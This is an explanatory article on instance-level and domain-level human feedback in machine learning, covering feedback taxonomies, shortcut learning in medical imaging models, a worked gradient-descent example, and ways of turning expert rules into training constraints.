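# Instance-level and domain-level human feedback for training machine learning models

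## The two levels of feedback and the cases in between

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people supply to change what a model learns. It comes at two levels. *Instance-level feedback* is a person's judgment of individual examples, such as a label on a photograph or a choice between two chatbot answers. *Domain-level feedback* is a person's statement about the task itself, such as which properties of the input should matter or what rule the answers should follow.

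A radiologist helping a hospital train a model to read chest X-rays can mark each scan as showing a collapsed lung or not, or she can state once that the answer should depend only on the lungs. Labeling the scans takes her many hours, and the labels don't specify which part of the image matters. The statement takes a minute and applies to every scan the hospital will ever make, but someone else, usually an engineer, then has to work out how to change the neural network to follow it.

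### What training does, and what it leaves open

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can use, such as a word in an email, a blood pressure reading or a bright line across an image. In a spreadsheet, the features are the columns. A neural network learns its own features from raw pixels or text.

Training then means searching for the settings of the model, its parameters, that give the smallest total error on a collection of examples. Yang and Zelikman (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, write this in one line:

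$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x, y; \theta)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, made of inputs $x$ with their right answers $y$. The *loss* $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output for $x$ gets further from $y$. $\Theta$ is the set of allowed parameter settings, and $\hat\theta$ is the setting the search ends up with. Engineers often add a second term, a *regulariser* $R$, so that the search minimises $L + \lambda R$ instead. The regulariser penalises something other than wrong answers, such as large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

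The formula puts no condition on how the model gets its answers right. Suppose that half of 1,000 training scans show a collapsed lung. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube called a chest drain into the patient's chest, so 450 of the 500 sick patients have a drain, while only 10 of the healthy ones do. A model that detects only drains gets 940 of the 1,000 scans right. It will do about as well on a *held-out test*, meaning fresh scans of the same kind that the engineers kept out of training. But if the model is used in an emergency room, where nobody has a drain yet, it will label every patient healthy.

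The drain is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on one has learned a *shortcut*. The emergency room is a *shifted test*, a test on data where the correlations differ from those in training. The numbers above are made up, but a real network has made this association. Baltruschat and colleagues, whose 2019 study *CLARiTy* (2025) cites, used heat maps of the pixels behind each prediction and found a network that associated chest drains with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Newer models also use shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined a model that takes both images and text. When prompted to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, the model used "wiring" (pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads) as one of its top concepts. *RoentMod*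 (2025) suggests that a model trained on many diseases at once can take a subtler shortcut, using one finding as a stand-in for another that tends to occur with it.

Text data can also contain spurious cues. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of 15 studies, describes a popular collection of newsgroup posts in which certain punctuation marks appear more often in one topic than another because of who wrote the posts. Classifiers learn to use the punctuation, which raises their scores on held-out test data. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) therefore notes that standard evaluation has trouble finding this kind of bug unless someone also inspects what the model's predictions are based on.

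### Two levels, three places to intervene

An engineer can change three parts of the formula: the data, the loss, and the set of allowed parameters. *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) combines these with two levels of feedback to form a taxonomy of six cells. It considers situations where an expert without technical training, such as a doctor, lawyer, or social worker, reacts to some information about a model, and a practitioner has to turn that reaction into an update. The paper defines *domain-level* feedback as high-level and conceptual, and *observation-level* feedback as capturing how the model should behave on a few specific data points. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each cell.

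| | Change the dataset | Change the loss | Change the parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-level | Generate images with and without the tennis player, so that the player stops predicting the racket | Add a regulariser that penalises unequal treatment of groups | Let the expert edit the weights of a simple, transparent model |
| Observation-level | Ask the expert to label selected points | Ask whether two people should get the same treatment, and learn a fairness constraint from the answers | Add or remove input features with the expert's help |

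The columns are looser than they look, because a single piece of feedback can often go into any of them. Chen and colleagues imagine a public official who wants a model of project funding to respect one condition: the larger the population a project serves, the better its chance. The practitioner could add or remove data points until the data show that pattern. She could add a regulariser that penalises violations. Or she could search only among models that satisfy the condition by construction. These are technically quite different, and the official neither knows nor cares which one she picks. (*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* arrives at nearly the same three routes for text models, and notes that nobody had yet tested which route suits which task.)

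The taxonomy goes back to an earlier version of the paper, *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (2022), and it applies well outside medicine. A lawyer reviewing a model that predicts recidivism, meaning whether a convicted person will offend again, might read individual files and object to particular predictions, or she might object to a whole class of them. Chen and colleagues mention an expert's rule that everyone under 18 should get a negative label.

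### The same distinction under other names

Other fields made this distinction earlier under different names. Interactive learning, in which a program asks a person questions while it trains, usually calls the two levels *instances* and *features*. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, built a text classifier that asked its teacher which category a document belongs to and whether a word is relevant. They call a feature relevant if it is highly likely to help separate documents in the category from the rest. Their example is "ct", an abbreviation of "cents" that marks news stories about company earnings, but which a teacher who doesn't know the abbreviation will mark as irrelevant. Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, used the same terms for DUALIST, a system that learns from labels on words and on documents. *Interactive Machine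 Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024) replaces single words with labelling rules, which its system extracts automatically and presents to the expert alongside individual documents.

Yang and Zelikman call observation-level feedback *local* and domain-level feedback *global*. These terms shift the emphasis to how many inputs the feedback covers, whereas *instance* and *feature* describe what kind of thing the person is judging.

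Research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains a system on rewards inferred from people's judgements, makes the difference explicit. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe feedback by six attributes. One of them, *abstraction*, is whether the person judges a raw instance of behaviour or some abstract feature of it. A separate one, *granularity*, is how long a stretch of behaviour the judgement covers, from a single step to a whole episode, and a third, *intent*, records among other things whether the person means to evaluate, instruct or describe. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, likewise keep "content level" apart from granularity. They illustrate it with a household robot. Its owner can score one action from 1 to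 5, which is instance-level, or mention a liking for the yellow tablecloth in summer, which is feature-level. (They have a third content level, "meta", for remarks such as the owner's admission of bad eyesight, which tell the engineer how far to trust the other feedback.)

In these frameworks, a person can comment on a feature of a single action, as in "You held the duster too close to the glasses." Feature-level and global are therefore different properties, but a taxonomy with only two levels has to combine them.

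### Scope and content

Forcing every kind of feedback into one of two levels leads to questionable and conflicting classifications. Chen and colleagues call it domain-level feedback when a radiologist describes the region of interest in X-rays, and observation-level when the radiologist draws a box around the fracture in each one. That distinction is reasonable, but they also classify an expert's choice of which features a model may use as observation-level, although that choice applies to every input. Yang's Stanford course slides, *Human in the Loop*, likewise call a change of feature space local (observation-level). Sources also disagree about concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people have names for, such as whether a knee has a bone spur, and then compute the answer from those. Chen and colleagues list these models under observation-level feedback, while Yang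 and Zelikman list them under global (domain-level) feedback.

Most of this disagreement goes away if we ask about the scope and content of feedback separately. *Scope* is whether the feedback applies to one case, all cases, or all cases that meet some condition. *Content* is whether the person gives a verdict on what the output should be or a reason, meaning a statement about what the output should depend on.

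| | Verdict: what the output should be | Reason: what the output should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| One case | Label; correction; choice between two outputs | Rationale: highlighted words, a box around the fracture |
| All cases, or all that meet a condition | Rule: nobody under 18 gets a positive label | Feature label; region of interest for every scan; list of features to drop |

Instance-level feedback is in the top left cell, and domain-level feedback is in the bottom row. The top right cell holds the cases in between, usually called *rationales*, which are reasons attached to one example. A *feature label*, in the bottom right cell, is a person's judgement that a feature is relevant or that it indicates a certain class, as when the teacher in Raghavan and colleagues' work approves the word "ct".

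An expert's list of features to drop belongs in the bottom-right cell, whatever Chen and colleagues call it. Concept bottleneck models need feedback from two cells, which explains why both ways of classifying them seemed reasonable. Someone chooses the concepts the model should go through, which is a reason with general scope. Someone also records whether each concept is present in each scan, and these records are verdicts on single cases, though only about an intermediate question. The classification also depends on the task. Yang and Zelikman's example of observation-level feedback is a radiologist who outlines structures on X-rays by hand. The outline is a label if the model's job is to draw outlines, but a rationale if its job is diagnosis.

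Rationales deserve their own cell because they apply to more than the example they come with. *Simultaneous Active Learning of Classifiers & Attributes via Relative Feedback* (Biswas and Parikh, 2013) describes a system in which the program guesses that an image shows a forest and a person replies that it is "too open to be a forest". The reply is about one image, but taken literally it also implies that any image more open than this one is not a forest. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) studies a related formal model, in which a teacher justifies a label by comparing two examples and naming a feature that distinguishes them, such as a symptom that one patient has and the other lacks. In earlier work on that model, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that such explanations can make learning significantly easier than labels alone do.

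Rules fit the table least neatly. "Nobody under 18" is a verdict, but it also gives part of a reason by naming a feature, age. The public official's condition about population is closer to a reason, since it fixes the direction of an influence without fixing any single output. Comparisons can also belong in more than one place. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people usually compare instances but could compare something more abstract, as the robot's owner does when expressing a general preference for blue pillows over green ones. The table helps identify what a piece of feedback commits the person to, but some feedback will fall between categories.

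An engineer may apply feedback at a different scope from the one the person had in mind. In an experiment described in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Smith-Renner and colleagues explained a text classifier's individual predictions to people and asked for corrections to the words behind them. When someone endorsed a word for a class, the system raised that word's weight for the class by 20 percent and lowered its weight for the opposite class by as much. The classifier had one weight per word and class, so a remark about one document changed how it treated that word in all documents. *RLBFF* (2025) takes comments that people wrote about individual chatbot responses and has a language model extract the principles behind them, so a complaint about one answer becomes a standard that could apply to others. Chen and colleagues write that the practitioner may have to decide whether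 to treat a piece of feedback as domain-level or observation-level. Since that decision can be wrong, it seems best to classify feedback by what the person said and to treat any widening of its scope as the engineer's inference.

### Four points of comparison

Yang and Zelikman write that instance-level feedback is precise, which makes it straightforward to train on, but ambiguous, because the learner has to infer the underlying rule. This ambiguity makes spurious and uninterpretable features more likely. Domain-level feedback, they write, gives clear and interpretable features but can be hard to turn into a model update. The notes cite no experiments for these points, so they are best read as claims to check.

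Precision is how exactly a piece of feedback specifies what should hold, and for which inputs. The claim that labels are more precise is open to question. Teso and colleagues discuss EluciDebug, an email sorter whose users could directly raise or lower the importance of each word, and they call this a "very precise form of feedback" in contrast to labels. A user who files a colleague's message about baseball under "personal" can't control whether the program learns from the word "baseball" or from the colleague's name. Yang and Zelikman themselves remark, a few pages later, that experts may prefer manipulating a model to labelling because it is more precise. Both views are partly right, because a label specifies only the output for one input, while an edited weight specifies one feature's influence on all inputs, and each does so exactly. The instruction "Concentrate on the lungs" specifies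 neither exactly, so precision seems to depend on how formal the feedback is at least as much as on its level.

Feedback is ambiguous to the extent that materially different models all fit it. In the drain example, a drain detector and a lung reader agree on 940 of the 1,000 scans, so a radiologist who labels only those scans does not help distinguish the two. A well-chosen label can remove this ambiguity. In a simple case from Chen and colleagues with two candidate classifiers, the expert can pick out the same classifier either by labelling a single point on which the two disagree or by stating that the model should not use the vertical feature. Domain-level statements also leave gaps, partly because experts cannot always say what they know. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) pairs experts' scores for proposals with their written accounts of how they judge, and describes expert judgement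 as partly tacit and not always easy to put into words. If so, a list of stated criteria can be clear but incomplete.

Chen and colleagues argue that an expert who cares only about accuracy on data like the training data may have little to add to what the model already learns from the labels. This is plausible when labels are plentiful but too strong when they are scarce, because Raghavan and colleagues found that feature feedback considerably speeds up the early stages of learning in text categorisation. A test on held-out data from the training distribution can therefore show whether feedback reduces the number of labels needed, but only a test on data from a shifted distribution can show whether it stopped the model from relying on a spurious feature.

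Interpretable feedback does not necessarily produce an interpretable model. A radiologist's sentence about lungs is interpretable because she wrote it in words. The trained network may base its answer entirely on the lungs rather than the drain, as she intended, and still compute that answer in a way that neither she nor the engineer can follow.

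## What labels on individual examples tell a learner and what they leave open

A label gives the right output for one input. In the training formula, each example is a pair, $(x, y)$, which doesn't include the reason for the label. To record more about an example, such as which features mattered, *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* adds a third item, $s_i$, which ordinary labelled datasets lack.

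### How a label changes the weights

Take a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Training by *gradient descent* adjusts the weights a little after each example. The program computes the score, subtracts it from the label, multiplies the difference by the value of each feature and by a small constant $\eta$ (the learning rate), and adds the result to that feature's weight:

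$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,(y - s)\,x_j$$

This is the rule for squared error. The label $y$ appears only in the difference $y - s$, a single number that is the same for every weight. That number is exactly how far the score for this image has to move. The feature values, which the labeler did not influence, determine how much of the movement each weight contributes. A deep network has millions of weights instead of two, but the label still enters an update only through the error in the output.

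### The opacity and the tag

Suppose an engineer wants to train a model to detect lung opacity, a cloudy patch on an X-ray that can be a sign of pneumonia. The feature $x_1$ is 1 if the patch is there and −1 if it isn't. Each scanner also stamps a tag on its images, which the model takes as a second feature $x_2$, equal to 2 or −2. The hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, and $x_2 = 2x_1$ in every training image. A radiologist labels all the images correctly, so the label is $y = x_1$.

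Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first image shows an opacity and has features (1, 2) and label 1. Its score is 0, so the label minus the score is 1, and the weights become 0.1 and 0.2. The second image is of a healthy patient and has features (−1, −2) and label −1. Its score is −0.5, so the difference is −0.5, and the weights rise to 0.15 and 0.3. Each further image halves the remaining error, and the weights settle at (0.2, 0.4), where every training image's score equals its label.

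Any pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fits all the labels perfectly, and the pairs' outputs differ only on images outside the training set. The table shows the outputs of four such pairs for a patient who has an opacity, first with the usual tag and then with the tag reversed.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Score with the usual tag | Score with the tag reversed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 |
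| (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | −0.6 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | −1 |

Gradient descent ended at (0.2, 0.4) because it started from zero and every update was a multiple of (1, 2). This pair of weights has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. If the hospital then swaps its two scanners, a patient with an opacity scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and a healthy patient scores 0.6. The model is now wrong about every patient, although the radiologist made no mistakes and the model would have scored perfectly on a held-out test before the swap.

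Labelling more images from the same source doesn't help, because each new label repeats the equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ and leaves the same line of solutions. Only a *counterexample*, an image in which the opacity and the tag disagree, adds a second equation.

### Why training favours the stronger or simpler feature

The tag supplies 0.8 of the score and the opacity only 0.2 because the tag's numbers are twice as large. Its weight therefore grows twice as fast and then multiplies a number twice as large. If the engineer had recorded the tag as 0.5 and −0.5, the same labels would have led to weights of (0.8, 0.4). Reversing the tag would then have lowered the score from 1 to 0.6, which is still on the right side of zero. So the choice of units, which has nothing to do with medicine, determined how much the learner relied on the tag, something the labels had left open.

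A feature can also have an advantage because it is simpler. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The inputs are long strings of 1s and −1s, and the right answer depends on whether the first two entries differ. Neither entry predicts the answer alone, so the network has to learn to combine them. The third entry is spurious, but it matches the right answer in nearly all training examples.

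The network learns the third entry first, and that entry's weight grows exponentially. Soon the network gets almost every training example right by a wide margin. The errors that drive the updates are then tiny, so the weights for the true rule hardly grow. By the end of the training run the theorem describes, accuracy is close to 100% on the examples where the shortcut works and close to 0% on the others. Without the third entry, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the true rule.

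The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the strings get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that when exceptions keep a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule but doesn't unlearn the shortcut. This result is less discouraging, and its setting seems closer to most real datasets.

### Equal test scores, different models

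Engineers usually start a neural network from random weights rather than zero. In the opacity example, starting at (0.4, −0.2) leads to (0.6, 0.2), a model that still classifies images correctly when the tag is reversed, though narrowly. Two engineers with the same data and code could therefore get models that give the same answer on every image from the old hospital but different answers on every image after the scanners swap.

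D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that real systems behave this way. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their starting point and other random choices during training. The copies did about equally well on ordinary photographs but diverged on corrupted ones. Ten models trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina likewise diverged on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Genetics has a problem similar to that of the opacity and the tag. People inherit some gene variants together so often that a predictor can use either one, and the data barely distinguish them.

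Underspecification is a separate problem from the bias towards simple features, which makes models err in a predictable direction. When several trained copies of a model differ in ways the held-out set doesn't test, an engineer who keeps the one with the best score may be choosing its behaviour on data unlike the held-out set almost at random.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The best-known evidence that labels can train a model to detect the wrong thing comes from hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only about 1% of the others.

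*AUC* is the chance that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two places together and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The 0.931 is less impressive than it looks, because ranking patients only by which hospital they came from gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone.

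A second network, trained to identify which hospital a scan came from, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai scans. One cue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. But removing the tokens wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH scan were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

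To test whether the pneumonia models used this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
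| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model performed on held-out scans and the less of that performance carried over to Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain. But the gap between the two columns is statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one. Because the design changed only the rates, this is much stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have had other causes.

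Collecting all the data in one place doesn't avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department scans from inpatient scans every time, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the scans by hand. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, scans from a single region were expected to offer fewer shortcuts, but models trained on them also did well on internal tests and badly on outside ones. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* cropped the images to the lungs and removed large age differences between the groups, but the networks could still recognise the source of the data.

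### Shortcuts in current models

The pneumonia network had about seven million parameters, tiny by today's standards. Pathologists now use *foundation models*, large models that a developer trains once on broad data, mostly without labels, so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. The pathology models take images of stained tissue as input, and each laboratory stains tissue slightly differently.

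de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 image patches. With one of them, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier using the model's output could name the medical centre for 99.3% of patches and the type of cancer for only 83%. Only one of the ten, Virchow2, grouped images more by cancer type than by centre, and only slightly.

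A model can contain information about the hospital without relying on it, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the models' mistakes. They classified each patch by the known patches most similar to it. When Phikon-v2 led to a wrong answer, the closest misleading patch came from the patient's medical centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) has since compared 20 models on three benchmarks and found much the same ranking on each, which suggests that sensitivity to the laboratory is a lasting property of a model.

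Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) compressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with 22 different JPEG settings and varied how strongly each class of object was tied to one setting. As the tie got stronger, the trained models became less accurate on the original test photographs and more accurate on test photographs with the same tie. No labeller could have caught this by looking, because the compression setting doesn't change which object a photograph shows.

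Models that take both images and text also have shortcuts. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked them to count the part that had been changed. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number for that animal or object. Like the tag, the animal's identity almost always predicts the answer, so a test with normal rabbits can't show whether a model counts ears. Turning reasoning on for four of the models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

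An earlier benchmark gave even lower scores. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 124 questions about real images in which a misleading cue pointed to a wrong answer. The best model got 37.9% right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, while the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. But Yang and colleagues picked the 124 from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so the set was bound to be hard. It shows that many kinds of misleading cues exist, but not how often a user would run into one.

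Robot-control models can also act on shortcuts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trained such models on simulated tasks, with each group of tasks tied to its own camera angle. When the test broke that tie, one model never completed the task it was instructed to do. It scored 0.65 on a measure of how far it instead carried out the tasks that had been paired with that camera angle. Changing only what the model learned to predict during training lowered that score to 0.06 and raised success on the instructed task to 0.44. The full method, which adds another component, reached 0.05 and 0.58, so this shortcut was largely avoidable.

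### When the labels are wrong or the labellers disagree

The examples so far have used only correct labels, but real labels include mistakes, which add another source of ambiguity. Suppose the radiologist in the opacity example mislabels a random 10% of the images. Images with an opacity now have an average label of 0.8, and training with squared error converges towards the average, so the weights end up near (0.16, 0.32). With enough data, random mistakes of this kind shrink the scores but don't change their signs, so the model is less confident but gives the same answers.

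Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Suppose one hospital labels faint opacities as pneumonia and another doesn't. A model can reproduce both sets of labels only if it detects which hospital an image came from, as well as what the lungs look like. The labellers have therefore made the hospital a spurious feature, and a model that uses it will do better on a held-out test.

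Something like this may have happened in the pneumonia study. Its labels came from radiologists' written reports. For Mount Sinai, people labelled 405 reports by hand, and a program trained on those 405 then labelled the rest. The program counted a scan as positive whenever the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the NIH and Indiana labels. Zech and colleagues add that radiologists differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis, and list these differences in standards among the likely reasons for Mount Sinai's very high pneumonia rate.

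Bad labels also make shortcuts harder to measure. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested whether MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text, finds collapsed lungs more easily when the scan shows a chest drain. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from another program, and when the researchers checked five of these images by eye, they found drains in three that the program had marked "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but these errors make the 0.028 gap hard to interpret. In a second public dataset, they found an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

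The usual remedy is to ask several people about each example and take the majority answer, which takes more labelling time. Alzahrani and colleagues collected 25 answers for each picture in their human study. Taking the majority works well for counting ears, where a wrong answer is a slip. For faint opacities, it may only replace one hospital's standard with whichever standard is more common among the people asked. The labels alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, because an average of 0.8 can come from one careless radiologist who is wrong one time in ten or from ten careful radiologists, one of whom disagrees with the rest.

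### Whether broader data would be enough

A learner that can't tell the opacity from the tag using labels from one hospital might be able to with labels from many. The best evidence for this is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP's accuracy drops by about 6 percentage points on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, compared with about 12 for ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

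Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated the cause of the difference. They found the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, so they could train one model on captions and another on class labels using the same images. The captions made no difference to robustness. The cause was almost entirely the greater diversity of CLIP's images. They cite earlier work showing that adding more images of the same kind raises accuracy in general but doesn't reduce the extra accuracy lost on shifted tests. This matches the opacity example, where an equation adds information only if it doesn't repeat an earlier one.

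Medical results also suggest that more training data makes models more robust, up to a limit. *RoentMod* used synthetic scans to correct shortcuts in its chest X-ray model, but found that models trained on many more patients did better on scans from outside hospitals. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an analysis by Kömen and colleagues of 20 pathology models in which robustness rose with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.692), although none was fully robust. Making the model larger seems to help less. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve pathology foundation models were all more robust than older networks, but that mid-sized ones did as well as the largest.

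Researchers can also introduce variety deliberately. Yang and colleagues trained a model on synthetic images with many kinds of misleading cue, then tested it on kinds it hadn't seen. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, which suggests that a model can learn to avoid shortcuts in general, not just those in its training set. But it lost about 14 points on ordinary questions, where the shortcuts had led to right answers.

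But a larger dataset doesn't always have weaker correlations. Stojnić and colleagues compared models trained on the standard ImageNet with models trained on a much larger version with about 21,000 classes. The larger version had a stronger association between JPEG settings and classes, and the models trained on it were more sensitive to compression. The pneumonia study had the same problem on a small scale, because pooling two hospitals with very different rates of disease made the hospital a useful predictor.

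Adding more varied data removes a shortcut only if the correlation behind it fails to hold somewhere in that data, and some correlations hold almost everywhere. Scans from a hundred more hospitals, for example, would mostly show the same link between chest drains and collapsed lungs. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model that exploits common medical practice may do well at many hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

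## Turning an expert's statement about features into a training signal

A radiologist can say in one sentence that a model should not treat chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. But gradient descent works on numbers, so an engineer has to convert the sentence into a change to the parameter space, the loss or the data.

How an engineer converts an expert's statement into a training signal can determine whether the statement has any effect. In the opacity example, the radiologist might say, "Go by the opacity, not the scanner tag." Training on labels alone produced weights of (0.2, 0.4), and a patient with an opacity scored −0.6 after the hospital swapped its scanners. Depending on the conversion, that score can rise to 1, rise to 0.6 or stay at −0.6.

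### Deleting or rescaling a feature

The most direct way to use the expert's statement is to delete the tag from the input. The score is then $w_1x_1$, and since the labels are still $y = x_1$, only $w_1 = 1$ fits them. The model's weights become (1, 0), which give the right answer whatever the tag's value. Deletion is a *hard* constraint because no amount of later data can make the model use the tag again.

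A *soft* constraint discourages the model from using the tag but doesn't prevent it. One way to impose such a constraint is to shrink the feature. If the engineer multiplies the tag by a constant $c$ and trains from zero, the tag supplies $4c^2/(1+4c^2)$ of the score. This share is 0.8 for the original tag and 0.2 if she divides it by four. With the smaller tag, the scanner swap lowers the patient's score from 1 to 0.6.

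Both methods work only if the tag has its own column. In the pneumonia scans, most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital, so there was no column to delete. Even in a table, other columns can carry the same information. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, trained models to predict wildfire severity from four weather measurements and the fire's location. A model using only location scored 92.9% as high as the full model on regions outside the training data. Removing a feature at an expert's request may therefore hardly change its influence.

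### Penalising violations in the loss

The engineer can instead keep the tag and minimise $L + \lambda w_2^2$. Every pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fits the labels equally well, so the penalty breaks the tie, and (1, 0) wins for any positive $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is small, though, gradient descent first arrives near (0.2, 0.4) and then creeps along the line, so an engineer who stops training early gets a model that still relies on the tag. (Penalties on regions that people mark in an image follow the same principle.)

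Many expert statements are about direction, like the public official's condition that a larger population should improve a project's chance of funding. This property is called *monotonicity*. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, write the penalty for breaking it as

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{\ell \in \alpha} \max\Big(0,\, -\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_\ell}\Big)^2\Big]$$

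Here $\alpha$ is the set of features that should never lower the output as they increase. The derivative is the slope of the model's output as feature $\ell$ increases. A slope of −0.3 adds 0.09 to the penalty, and a positive slope adds nothing. The program estimates the average from 1,024 random inputs, redrawn at each training step.

A low penalty doesn't guarantee that the model obeys the rule everywhere. Liu and colleagues trained a network this way on COMPAS, a recidivism dataset in which four of the thirteen features should only raise the risk score. For one defendant, plots for each of the four features showed no violation. But a search found another input that scored higher than the defendant even though its values on those four features were all equal or lower. They therefore solve for the smallest slope anywhere in the input space. If it is negative, they raise $\lambda$ and train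 again.

The alternative is a network that can't break the rule. For example, if all its weights are non-negative, its output can never fall as an input rises. But a network of the usual kind with that restriction can represent only convex functions (curves that never bend downwards), and many true relationships aren't convex. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same reasons against both options, and uses automated theorem provers to enforce monotonicity in ordinary networks.

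Monotonicity is also a weaker statement than it sounds. "The score must not fall as the opacity grows" is true of (0.2, 0.4), and even of (0, 0.5), a model that ignores the opacity altogether. Kriuk turns this observation into a bound. A model that ignores a feature satisfies any rule about that feature's direction, so the worst such a rule can do is make the learner give the feature up:

$$0 \le P \le \Delta$$

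$P$ is the performance that the best model loses because of the constraint, and $\Delta$ is what it would lose if the engineer deleted the feature. The bound covers hard constraints and penalties of any strength, even when the rule has the wrong direction. It applies to the best model in each class rather than to the one that training finds. In Kriuk's experiments, constrained models sometimes did slightly worse than models without the features.

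In practice, monotonicity constraints often reduce predictive performance only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, added them to models of loan default and bankruptcy on five public datasets. The constraints lowered AUC by roughly zero to 2.9%, typically by less than 0.2% on the large datasets and by 2 to 3% on small ones with many constrained features.

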